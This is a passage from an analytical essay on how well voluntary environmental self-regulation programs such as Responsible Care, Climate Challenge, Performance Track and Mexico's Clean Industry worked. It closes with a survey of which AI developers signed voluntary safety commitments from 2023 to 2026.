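The unadjusted figures look much better for Responsible Care. Between 1990 and 2000, average pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at others. A company executive could truthfully quote those figures as evidence that the program worked.

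In the economists' model, most of this lead would have happened anyway. Over the whole period, members' plants averaged three times as much pollution per employee as the others, a gap of about 1.1 on the logarithmic scale. If nine tenths of a gap remains after each year, members would have narrowed it by about 0.11 a year without any program. They narrowed it by about 0.10. This calculation is crude, since the model also compares plants within industries and adjusts for their size, but it shows how members could have a large lead even if the program had no benefit.

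The members' progress is therefore evidence for the program if dirty plants usually stay dirty, but not if they clean up by themselves. King and Lenox's estimate also depended on an assumption about which of these happens.

A few extreme plants may also have driven the averages. The spread of pollution per employee across plants was about ten times its mean, so one huge polluter that installed a scrubber could noticeably change the average for all members. The logarithmic model gives that plant's percentage change no more weight than a small paint factory's. This makes the model a better guide to what a typical member did, though the average is more useful for judging total pollution.

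In the working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also looked for groups of plants that had benefited. Economic theory suggests that some members might work to keep the program credible even while others free ride, but they found no sign that larger plants or larger firms did so. The dirtiest plants did somewhat better than clean ones, perhaps because they had more to learn from other members. But the estimated effect was a statistically significant reduction in pollution for only about 1% of the members' yearly observations, and a significant increase for about a third.

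As with 33/50, this comparison misses any benefit that spread to non-members. Pollution per employee can also rise because a plant automates and needs fewer workers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked for this by studying total pollution, and again found no evidence of a reduction.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

After the 2010 explosion on BP's drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the national commission on the spill recommended that the offshore oil industry adopt a program modelled on Responsible Care. Nobody had yet tested whether Responsible Care had prevented any accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) did so in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001.

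They counted accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three, which employers must report to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Their main estimate is that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the program, they estimated 0.66 accidents prevented.

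In a presentation of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, members had more accidents than other firms, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The claim that the program prevented accidents therefore rests on an estimate of how many members would have had without it. The table shows what the instrumental-variable model implies.

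| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Without the program | With the program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reportable accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents tied to the codes or to chemical processes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The first two differences are significant only at the 10% level, and the third is not significant. The second row also contradicts the estimate for all accidents. Accidents tied to the codes or to chemical processes, such as leaks and explosions, are a subset of all accidents (212 of 304), so members without the program could not have had 6.70 of them a year but only 4.31 accidents in total. This contradiction was possible because the model estimated each row separately, and it shows that the data only loosely constrain the estimates of what would have happened without the program.

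The gap between 2.99 and 0.66 comes from different assumptions about who joined. Matching assumes that members were no more dangerous than their recorded traits suggest. Adding 0.66 to the members' actual 1.59 gives 2.25 accidents without the program, so matching implies a reduction of about 29%. The model with instruments also allows for unrecorded dangers, such as an unusually reactive process. Its estimates imply that, without the program, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as non-members. If so, adverse selection was strong, and matching would badly understate the benefit.

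The larger figure depends on one main instrument, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that the law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that firms with a high share must install controls anyway, so joining costs them little extra, and that equipment for capturing fumes is unrelated to guardrails or pressure valves. The second claim is doubtful, because a plant that replaces a flammable solvent to reduce its hazardous emissions also removes a fire risk. The new controls might therefore prevent accidents even if the company never joined.

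The link between the instrument and membership is also less reliable than it looks. It was strong in the accident data, but when Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, studied the years from 1995 to 2010, the share did not predict membership. They had expected firms with a higher share to be less likely to join, because firms already paying for compulsory controls would be reluctant to take on the extra costs of a voluntary program. Since economists can give equally sensible reasons for the share to raise or lower membership, the instrument is a weak basis for claiming that a program prevented two thirds of its members' accidents.

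The smaller estimate is easier to believe. But when Li and colleagues applied a model similar to the original to their later data, they found no significant reduction in accidents. The program may have helped early on, when managers still remembered Bhopal vividly, and other companies may then have caught up. OSHA's 1992 safety standard for dangerous chemical processes applied to members and nonmembers alike. If it had the most effect at hazardous plants, and members owned more of them, it could also explain part of the early improvement.

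### Why safety might improve when emissions do not

The same program can reduce accidents without reducing emissions, because companies have a stronger interest in preventing accidents. An explosion can destroy a plant, kill employees and raise the company's insurance premiums. Routine emissions of a legal chemical cost the company little, so reducing them may not be profitable.

Safety is also often cheaper to improve than emissions. A plant manager can order an inspection of the pressure valves this week, and the people who work beside them have good reason to do it properly. Replacing a production line that leaks solvent vapour takes money and a decision from headquarters. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran describe Responsible Care as a way to get senior managers' attention. For example, executives from leading firms put pressure on laggards at regional meetings. That attention can be enough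 to get a blocked valve found, but not to get a production line replaced.

The industry created Responsible Care after a disaster, so a manager with limited time may well have worked on the process safety code before the pollution code. If the accident estimates are even roughly right, peer pressure can work without penalties when a company already has its own good reasons to follow the code.

### The audits that became compulsory in 2005

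By 2002 the original codes had lost much of their purpose. Laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the codes, up from 13% in 1988, according to a source that Vidovic and colleagues cite in a 2013 draft of their study. Members that had put every practice in place had nothing further to work toward, and some had begun to distance themselves from the program.

Critics also doubted that members did what they had promised. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organization, telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

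The association approved compulsory outside certification in June 2002 and launched the process in 2004. Members could get certificates starting in 2005 and had to finish their first round of audits by the end of 2007. Independent, accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Certificates lasted three years.

A company could choose between two certificates. One covered the program's own management system, and the other, RC14001, combined it with ISO 14001 so that an exporter did not have to pay for two audits. Like ISO 14001, both covered management procedures and set no limit on emissions. A company also had to publish some environmental information, which gave outsiders slightly more information than the old self-assessments had. In 2012 the association added new codes on product safety and process safety.

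The change was close to the experiment King and Lenox had wanted, because a program that had relied on trust began checking its members while the rest of the industry continued as before.

### What the audits did to emissions

In their final results, published in 2019, Vidovic and colleagues compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after 2005, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, they found no discernible effect of certification on emissions, and the result held under several assumptions about self-selection.

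In their 2013 draft, which used a slightly larger sample of 935 plants, certified plants cut their yearly air emissions by about 27,600 pounds more than other plants, a difference that was significant only at the 10% level. On a logarithmic scale, which compares percentage changes, certified plants did about 5% worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The figure in pounds overstates the audits' effect because members' plants already polluted more. Before 2005, they emitted an average of 190,000 pounds a year, compared with 98,000 at other plants. If both groups had cut their emissions by 20%, members' plants would have cut 38,000 pounds each and the others about 20,000. The 18,000-pound difference would look like an effect of the audits even if they had done nothing.

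The logarithmic comparison avoids that mistake, but it exaggerates small changes at the many chemical plants that emit very little. On this scale, a plant whose emissions rise from zero to 100 pounds counts for more than one that cuts a million pounds in half. Random changes at tiny plants could therefore hide a real improvement at the largest ones.

The draft's model may also underestimate any benefit. It adjusts for the company's total emissions in the previous year and for the plant's share of them, which together amount to adjusting for the plant's own emissions that year. If an audit in 2005 led to a lasting cut in 2006, the model would attribute some of the lower emissions in 2007 to the plant's already lower emissions in 2006 instead of to the audit.

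Members may have improved later. On the logarithmic scale, their plants did about 10% better than expected in 2009 and 12% better in 2010, after doing slightly worse in 2005. Perhaps companies needed one full round of audits before the new procedures made a difference. But those were also years of deep recession, and the study had no measure of production. If members made more of the basic chemicals that car makers and builders stopped buying than nonmembers did, the drop in demand would have reduced their emissions.

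Correcting for self-selection did not settle how certification affected emissions. One method left the results almost unchanged. Another used the number and emissions of a company's other plants as instruments, and one version of it estimated the effect of certification in 2005 at minus seven million pounds per plant. The average member plant emitted only about 160,000 pounds, so the instruments evidently could not identify the effect.

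### What the audits did to accidents

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested whether the audits made plants safer. Using data from 1996 to 2010 on 1,136 facilities belonging to 566 firms, they found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

Accidents were so rare that only a very large change would have been detectable. The somewhat larger sample in their 2014 draft included 150 serious accidents over 16 years, 55 of them at members' facilities. The table gives yearly averages from the draft's counts.

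| Accidents per year | Members' facilities | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 2005–2010 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

These figures give no evidence that the audits helped. But two fewer accidents a year at members' facilities would have halved their total, and a drop that size can happen by luck in a single year. Members had no serious accidents in 2004, six in 2005, none in 2009 and five in 2010.

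Li and colleagues suggest that the audits added nothing because companies already had good reasons to prevent accidents. That fits the earlier explanation of why safety might improve without penalties, but it is less convincing because their data are consistent both with audits having no effect and with audits preventing a third of accidents.

### What the null results leave possible

Confidence intervals show how large an effect these studies could have missed. The table uses the estimates from the two drafts because the drafts include the standard errors needed to calculate the intervals.

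| Effect of certification | Estimate (standard error) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Air emissions, logarithmic scale | 0.048 (0.092) | 12% lower to 26% higher |
| Accidents per 100 facilities a year | 0.09 (0.27) | 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more |

Unless the model's assumptions are badly wrong, the interval for emissions rules out a cut of a third at a typical plant, so the results don't justify calling the audits a solution. The audits may still have cut emissions by 10%, which would be worthwhile if they were inexpensive. The interval for accidents rules out much less. Members averaged 0.81 accidents a year per 100 facilities, and the audits could have prevented about half of these, or made accidents considerably more common, without the study detecting it.

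The timing of certification adds to the uncertainty. Both studies treat all members as certified from 2005, but some waited until 2007. Members also knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and a sensible company would have started preparing at once. Any improvement it made in 2003 would count as part of its record before certification and make the audits look less useful.

Neither study shows whether the audits changed which companies belonged. This may be their most important omission, because a company with poor records might have resigned rather than let an auditor in. The economists left out plants that moved into or out of the program, to compare the same plants before and after. They also lacked membership lists for 2002 to 2004, when reluctant companies would have been deciding whether to leave. Li and colleagues say the association refused to provide the lists despite repeated calls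 and emails. If the audits drove out the worst members, the certificate became a better guide to which companies were careful, even if no company changed its behaviour.

These results are more discouraging than the American evidence on ISO 14001, although the association had modelled its certificate on that standard. One likely reason is that most members had been running some version of the program for years, so the auditors may mostly have confirmed procedures already in place. Plants also chose whether to seek ISO 14001, while Responsible Care's members had to accept an audit or leave their trade association, so some of ISO 14001's apparent success may reflect the enthusiasm of the companies that volunteered.

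### Why companies stayed

Companies had several reasons to remain in a program that may have done little for the environment. Lenox notes that the association had hoped from the start that the program would help avoid costly regulation. A good reputation with inspectors would be a more immediate benefit.

*Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) examines OSHA's inspections of members and other chemical companies. It concentrates on planned inspections because accidents and complaints trigger many of the others. If members had fewer accidents, they would get fewer of those other inspections even without OSHA favouring them. Planned inspections don't depend on recent events at the plant, so they are a better indication of which companies the inspectors trust.

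Responsible Care members had fewer planned inspections than other firms, and possibly more lenient ones. They were no less likely to be inspected overall, but they still faced less scrutiny because planned inspections are stricter than other inspections. This is firmer evidence of regulatory relief than Innes and Sam found for 33/50.

The relief, such as less frequent inspections, made sense only if membership in Responsible Care was a reliable sign of safety. Nobody had shown that it was, and the accident records give little support for it. In the data behind Li and colleagues' draft, members had 0.81 accidents a year per 100 facilities and other firms had 0.64, but the difference was not statistically significant. Members' plants were also larger, which may explain the difference.

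A second benefit came from the industry's shared reputation. After Bhopal, some insurers became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even one that posed no danger to the public.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured this shared risk with share prices. They searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and kept 92 that had injured or killed someone. For each accident, they calculated how far the shares of other companies with chemical operations departed from their expected value over the following five days. The full sample had 735 companies. Shares of the company responsible fell by about 1% on average, which suggests that investors took these accidents seriously.

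An accident at one company hurt other companies' share prices more after Bhopal than before it, but less after the industry adopted Responsible Care. Barnett and King also found signs that the program reduced the harm an accident at a member company did to the rest of the industry. They suggest that open days and regular contact with neighbours may have helped, because people who already understand a plant's risks learn less from an accident there and so have less reason to suspect other plants.

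The passing of time may explain part of this, because memories of Bhopal were fading during the 1990s anyway. It explains less well why accidents at members in particular became less damaging to share prices. Calmer investors don't establish that plants became safer, because a public relations campaign could produce the same share prices without any improvement in safety.

This is how the program could benefit the industry even though its members did not reduce pollution faster. Barnett and King cite Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) as evidence that it did. Other companies could share that benefit without joining the association, but only members got fewer planned inspections and the association's lobbying and legal help.

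## Other voluntary programs since 2000: how entry rules and sanctions affected who joined

Responsible Care, 33/50 and ISO 14001 were open to firms with bad records and had weak penalties, if any, for participants that fell short. Some other programs had stricter rules, so comparing programs might show whether their design affects who joins. Most research on voluntary programs cannot show this. Coglianese and Nash (2008) point out in *Government Clubs* that researchers usually compare firms inside one program with firms outside it, and all of those firms face the same rules.

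A program can try to keep out firms that only want the logo by setting an entry requirement, such as a clean legal record. It can also threaten participants with sanctions such as expulsion, which makes joining risky for a firm that plans to do nothing. Both measures reduce membership. Nash notes that trade associations depend on members' fees, and that a firm under pressure to improve may quit.

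### Four trade associations

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programs, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. According to Lenox's summary of the results, dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programs that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox and Nash speculate that this explains the difference.

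The four programs are presumably the four codes Nash describes in these industries, though the summary does not name them. Those codes are Responsible Care, the chemical distributors' Responsible Distribution Process (1991), the textile makers' Encouraging Environmental Excellence (1992) and the forest and paper companies' Sustainable Forestry Initiative (1994). Responsible Care probably attracted dirtier firms, since King and Lenox had already found this and the association says it never expelled anyone.

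In theory, expulsion should matter. Groups that police themselves successfully can usually punish members who cheat. Lenox cites New England lobstermen, who in some communities cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. Competition law mostly prevents companies from harming each other in this way, and a firm can escape any other penalty by leaving the program. Expulsion is therefore almost the only threat left, and it works only if membership is worth keeping.

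But the four codes differed in much more than their rules on expulsion. Chemical distributors had to stop doing business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with the code, while textile makers only had to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns. Chemical and forestry companies had to adopt their association's code to remain members. Textile companies did not, and only about a third of textile companies took part.

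The associations also had different aims. The chemical and forestry associations wanted their codes to repair the reputation of a whole industry. In one poll, about 55% of people believed that forest companies did not practice sustainable forestry. The textile makers wanted to set their products apart from cheap imports, and the firms that joined tended to supply companies such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes of conduct. A clean firm gains more from a program that sets it apart than from one that also improves the image of its dirty competitors. The textile program might therefore have attracted cleaner firms even without the threat of expulsion.

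Four programs are too few to separate these explanations. If two had attracted cleaner firms and two had attracted dirtier ones, an unrelated feature shared by exactly two programs would have a one in six chance of matching the two with cleaner firms.

The makeup of a program's membership might also affect whether it imposes sanctions. An association with mostly clean members can expel a laggard more easily than one that depends on fees from dirty firms. Expelling the worst members also makes the remaining group cleaner on average, even if the threat of expulsion deterred no firm from joining.

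### Ski resorts that assess themselves

The National Ski Areas Association created Sustainable Slopes in 2000, in partnership with the EPA, the Forest Service and other agencies. Its charter includes saving water and energy, reducing waste and protecting wildlife habitat. By 2010 more than 190 American ski areas had endorsed it, according to Little and Needham (2011). Under the charter, the association asks resorts to set goals and assess their own performance every year. SAM Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes* reports that even critics of the program recognized that a trade association had limited ability to enforce it.

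Rivera and De Leon (2004), in *Is Greener Whiter?*, studied the program's first years at ski areas in the western United States. They found that participants were more likely than other resorts to score poorly on a scorecard compiled by conservation groups. According to High Country News' *Ski areas green image not backed by action*, they blamed the program's lack of outside oversight, specific performance standards and sanctions, which allowed a resort to improve its reputation without doing more than the law required.

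Ski resorts complained that the data left out many of the steps they took to protect the environment. The data were scores from 2001 and 2002 by the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, an environmental group that grades resorts every year. Rivera and De Leon replied that no other outside information existed, as SAM Magazine's *Academics, Areas Differ on Sustainable Slopes* (2004) reports.

The industry's complaint matters because many large western ski areas are in national forests, where the government was considering tighter limits on development around 2000. One proposed plan for the White River National Forest in Colorado, home of Vail, Aspen and Breckenridge, would have forbidden ski areas to expand. A resort that wanted to build new runs had a particular reason to look green to the Forest Service, which was a partner in the program. If the conservation groups marked resorts down for expanding,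 the same building plans could have led a resort both to join and to score badly, even if it used water and energy as carefully as other resorts.

The study is therefore moderately good evidence that a program without checks attracted resorts that conservationists had reason to dislike. It is much weaker evidence about whether the program worked, because the scores come from its second and third years, when a resort that had just set its first goals would have made little progress.

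### Utilities that joined early and late

In 1993, President Clinton committed the United States to returning its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. His administration was considering tradable permits, which would have forced companies above a limit to buy permits from companies below it. Electric utilities were among the country's largest emitters, and their trade associations negotiated a voluntary program, Climate Challenge, with the Department of Energy instead. The department said on its website that an effective voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary.

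*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) describes how little the program required. Each utility set its own goals for 2000, reported its progress every year and conferred periodically with the department. The department reviewed the reports but did not penalize utilities that missed their goals, and a utility could leave at any time. By the end, utilities had signed 124 agreements, and the signatories accounted for about 60% of the industry's 1990 carbon emissions.

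Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 utilities, which generated 61% of the country's electricity between 1995 and 2000. They divided the participants into early and late joiners. Early joiners had helped design the program and enrolled in March 1995 at an official ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore. Late joiners enrolled after that.

The early joiners reduced their carbon dioxide emissions significantly more than utilities that stayed out, but late joiners and participants as a whole did not. An earlier study by Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider had also found no significant difference between participants and non-participants, but it covered only 1995 to 1997 and the 50 largest utilities east of the Rocky Mountains.

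Early joiners faced more political pressure in their home states, depended more on regulators, were more visible and had closer ties to the trade association. They had also invested significantly more in environmental improvements before the program than late joiners had. Those earlier investments could have put them at a disadvantage under a later mandate. For example, if the government required every utility to cut its emissions by 10% from their 1995 level, a utility that had already gone from 100 units to 80 by then would have to reach 72, while a rival still at 100 would only have to reach 90. The department had suggested that reductions recorded under Climate Challenge might count as credit against future requirements, which gave utilities that had already made cuts good reason to record them quickly.

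A utility that had done nothing had no cuts to record, but staying out became more awkward once others had joined. Nine months after the ceremony, the nonprofit Council on Economic Priorities put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because the utility had not joined Climate Challenge. Any utility could avoid that criticism by signing an agreement that carried no penalties.

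Studies of other programs also found that early joiners did better than later ones. Bi and Khanna found that the reductions under 33/50 came from plants that joined in its first year. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite a study of ISO 9000, a quality management standard, in which the first firms to adopt it outperformed later adopters. The study attributed this to the first firms wanting to improve their performance and the later ones responding to outside pressure.

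The evidence on emissions under Climate Challenge is weaker than it looks. Most participants joined at the ceremony, so the study had relatively few late joiners and could have missed a real reduction among them. Early joiners probably cut emissions only modestly faster than non-participants, because participants as a whole had no significant lead even though most had joined early. The program may also have had little to do with the early joiners' lead. They were under pressure from state politicians and had been investing before 1995, so they might well have cut emissions faster without joining.

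The difference in earlier investment is better evidence about who joined, because the program cannot have caused investment made before it began. It suggests that a program with no entry screen can start with committed members and attract weaker ones as joining becomes normal. An evaluation could then find that members are unusually good in the first year but the opposite five years later.

### A program that was hard to join

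The EPA launched Performance Track in 2000 for plants that were already doing well. A plant needed an independently assessed environmental management system, a sustained record of complying with environmental law, evidence of past achievements and a community outreach program. The 29-page application had to include three community references and commitments in four areas for the next three years. The EPA then checked the plant's legal record itself. By contrast, a company only had to send the EPA a short letter to join 33/50, and the agency supplied a one-paragraph sample.

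Performance Track members also faced more checks after joining. Each had to publish an annual report on its progress, EPA staff visited about 10% of members a year, and membership expired after three years unless the plant reapplied.

In return, the EPA made members a low priority for routine inspections. It also let them report less often under some air pollution rules and store hazardous waste without a permit for 180 days instead of the usual 90. These rewards were official, unlike any relief that participants in 33/50 received.

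Few plants joined. Membership grew only from 227 plants in 2000 to 533 in April 2008, even though EPA staff routinely contacted the managers of nearly 5,600 American facilities that had ISO 14001 certificates and so already met the management system requirement.

Coglianese and Nash think politics explains why government programs with the largest rewards have the fewest members. When an agency proposes to inspect some plants less, environmental groups and members of Congress ask what the public will get in return. The agency responds by making the program harder to join, and the extra demands deter more plants than the rewards attract. In 2006, for example, 31 environmental organizations asked the EPA not to expand Performance Track until it could show that the program's benefits justified reducing oversight. The agency went ahead with one further exemption, much more modest than its original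 proposals.

Membership may have been low simply because the rewards were small. The EPA estimated that two of the exemptions, on reporting and waste storage, would save the average facility about $1,350 a year. That would pay for 27 hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, and the application alone could easily take longer. About half the members held no major environmental permits, so they probably had few inspections to avoid. These plants must have joined mainly for something else, such as recognition from the EPA or contact with its senior officials.

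A program with few members can also be useful if it admits only careful plants. Inspectors and neighbours may learn more from a list of 533 such plants than from a list of 5,600 that any plant can join. Coglianese and Nash are right that such a small program cannot change an industry by itself, but it could still identify which plants deserve more trust.

In 2007 the EPA's Inspector General, an independent office within the agency, found that some Performance Track members did worse than their sector's average on legal compliance or toxic releases. The program's staff disputed the criticisms. A few below-average members would not ruin a program of this size, but the entry rules made such cases likely because they required a plant to obey the law and have a management system but did not compare its toxic releases with its competitors'.

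It is unknown whether members improved because of the program. For example, the EPA reported that members used 1.7 billion fewer gallons of water in 2005 than in 2004, but this figure doesn't show whether other plants made similar cuts. About two thirds of members' commitments concerned energy, water, waste and hazardous materials, where cuts also save money. Fewer than 5% of members reported reducing greenhouse gases, ozone-depleting gases or other substances with effects beyond the local area.

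Strict entry requirements make membership a reliable sign of good performance, but they also make it harder for a program to have much effect, because they exclude the plants that could improve most. Plants that have already fixed their worst problems have less left to improve.

### A certificate that helps inspectors choose

Foster and Gutierrez (2016), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, argue that certification under Mexico's Clean Industry program, which is separate from ISO 14001, reduced pollution even though the certified plants changed nothing.

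Mexico's environmental enforcement agency opened the program to state-owned plants in 1994 and to some private ones around 1997. A plant pays for an audit by a firm on the agency's list, and the auditor decides what the plant must change to meet the legal emission standards. Once the plant meets the standards, it gets a certificate, and the agency does not inspect it for at least two years. The number of certified plants rose from 228 in 2000 to 2,568 in 2007.

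The certificate formally requires only compliance with the law, but in practice a plant may have to do more, because auditors look at its equipment as well as its current emissions. For example, a factory that stays within the limits by running at half capacity might have to buy better filters to get certified.

Foster and Gutierrez start from the agency's main difficulty, which is that it can see what industry a plant belongs to but not how expensive it would be for that plant to comply. In their model, an uncertified plant *i* in industry *j* obeys the law if

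*C*ⱼ + *d*ᵢⱼ < *P*ⱼ × *M*

Here *C*ⱼ is the basic cost of complying in that industry, *d*ᵢⱼ is the plant's own additional cost, *P*ⱼ is the chance of an inspection and *M* is the fine. The agency wants as many plants as possible to comply but has to pay for every inspection. It does best by inspecting plants more often in industries where complying costs more, until the same share of plants complies in each industry. Suppose the fine is 100. In an industry with a basic cost of 10 and a 30% chance of inspection, plants comply if their additional cost is below 20. In an industry with a basic cost of 30, the agency needs a 50% chance of inspection to reach the same cutoff.

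Certificates help the agency because they give it information about individual plants. Suppose an industry has 100 plants, with total compliance costs spread evenly from just above 0 to 100. The fine is 100, and the agency can carry out 40 inspections a year. Each plant has a 40% chance of being inspected, so the 40 plants with costs below 40 comply. Suppose the 25 plants with the lowest costs then get certificates, perhaps to reassure lenders. The agency can spread its 40 inspections over the other 75 plants, raising their chance of being inspected to 53%.

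| Invented plants that comply | Before certificates | After certificates |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 that certify | 25 | 25 |
| The 75 that do not | 15 | 28 |
| All 100 | 40 | 53 |

Uncertified plants clearly improve while certified plants stay the same, so a researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that the certificate was useless or even harmful.

Foster and Gutierrez tested several versions of their model against Mexican records of certifications, inspections and failed inspections. In the only version that broadly fits the records, the plants with the lowest compliance costs in an industry get certificates, those with intermediate costs comply without certificates, and the rest break the law. Clean Industry therefore seems to have attracted the better performers within each industry, whereas Responsible Care's members were dirtier than similar firms.

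Across industries, however, certificates were more common in industries such as cement, synthetic materials and explosives than in coffee, natural fibres or wood products. Foster and Gutierrez suggest that a certificate is most valuable to a clean plant that outsiders would expect to be dirty. A clean explosives factory, for example, would gain more from a certificate than a chocolate factory, which most people already assume is safe.

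Earlier studies of the same program, which Foster and Gutierrez cite, differ on whether enforcement affected participation. Blackman and colleagues (2007) found that plants that had been inspected or fined were more likely to participate. Muñoz-Piña and colleagues (2006) found that past fines made no difference, but that large plants, exporters and suppliers to the government were more likely to certify. The 2007 result does not necessarily contradict Foster and Gutierrez, because a plant with past fines can still have low compliance costs, for instance if it broke the rules through carelessness.

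They used satellite estimates of airborne particles to measure the effect on pollution. Certification had little or no effect on emissions after they accounted for increased inspections in the same zip code. They conclude that the program still reduced emissions overall, because it led to more inspections and better targeting.

The second conclusion is less certain than the first because it relies on their model as well as the satellite data. Satellite measurements of the air over an area include pollution from traffic and other factories, and the agency's resources and strategy changed substantially during the period. An experiment would be hard to arrange. Offering certificates to a few randomly chosen plants would not be enough, because inspectors change their behaviour only when they can learn something about a whole industry from the certificates. Foster and Gutierrez think an experiment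 would have to cover all the plants in an industry.

The indirect benefit also depends on honest audits. If careless plants can buy certificates, inspectors will stop visiting some of the plants that most need a visit. Foster and Gutierrez cite an experiment in India by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in which auditors and plants both changed their behavior when incentives depended on random, accurate rechecks of the audits. That evidence is a better reason to check auditors than the suspicion that they go easy on paying clients.

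American inspectors seem to have been more lenient with participants in 33/50 and Responsible Care. This was riskier, because neither program determined whether a plant met legal emission limits.

### Rewards that only good performers can use

Entry rules and sanctions explain only part of who joined these programs. Climate Challenge had neither, yet its early members had invested more in the environment than later members. This is probably because it offered credit for past reductions, which only utilities that had already made reductions could use. A logo would not select for careful firms in this way, because it is at least as useful to careless ones.

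The Clean Industry certificate works similarly. Plants that could meet the legal limits cheaply had little to lose from an audit, but those that needed a new production line would have had to pay for it before receiving any benefit. Sustainable Slopes offered a better reputation to every resort that endorsed its charter, so the resorts facing the most criticism had the most to gain.

This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as the one based on expulsion, but it has the same weakness, because the programs covered different industries and each study measured performance differently. A program that tightened its entry rules while still recruiting from the same industry would be a much better test, if researchers could see which firms left or stopped applying. Responsible Care's compulsory audits might have provided such a test if the association had released its membership lists.

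The table compares the design of the programs and the evidence on each. Blank cells mean that these studies do not give an answer.

| Program | Entry screen | Outside check | Sanction | Who joined | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trade association codes | | Varied | Some had expelled members | Dirtier firms in at least one, cleaner firms in another | |
| Sustainable Slopes | None | None | None | Resorts with worse scores from conservation groups | |
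| Climate Challenge | None | Government review of utilities' own reports | None | Early joiners had invested more than late joiners | Larger cuts by early joiners, no significant difference overall |
| Performance Track | Legal record, management system and past achievements | Assessment of the management system, EPA visits to about 10% of members a year | | Plants that met the screen, though some were below their sector's average | |
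| Clean Industry | Compliance with legal emission standards | Audit by an approved firm, paid for by the plant | | Plants with low compliance costs for their industry | Little or none at certified plants, probably lower emissions overall |

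## Voluntary AI safety commitments and certificates, 2023 to 2026: who has joined

Between July 2023 and September 2026, governments asked frontier AI developers to sign four sets of safety promises. None of these sets leads to a certificate, but ISO/IEC 42001, the AI counterpart of ISO 14001, does. California passed two laws in September 2026 about the auditors who might one day check AI developers, but neither certifies developers.

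The table shows which of the best-known developers signed each set of promises. The entries for the EU code are as of August 2025, when the European Commission first published its list of signatories.

| Developer | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
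| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, after the summit | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter of three | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

The White House chose which companies to approach, so a "no" in this table can mean either that a company declined or that it was never invited.

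### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the first set of promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024, after it launched its own AI product.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight commitments. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognize AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and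 climate change.

The July version covered only future models more powerful than any already released. A company behind the leaders could therefore sign and release weaker models for years without having to meet any commitments. The September version closed this loophole by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the commitments, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The White House announced the signings, and the companies presumably gained some goodwill from the government. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

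### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments were easier to check because each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If the company could not stay below that level, it was not to develop or deploy the model.

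Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more signed later. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China.

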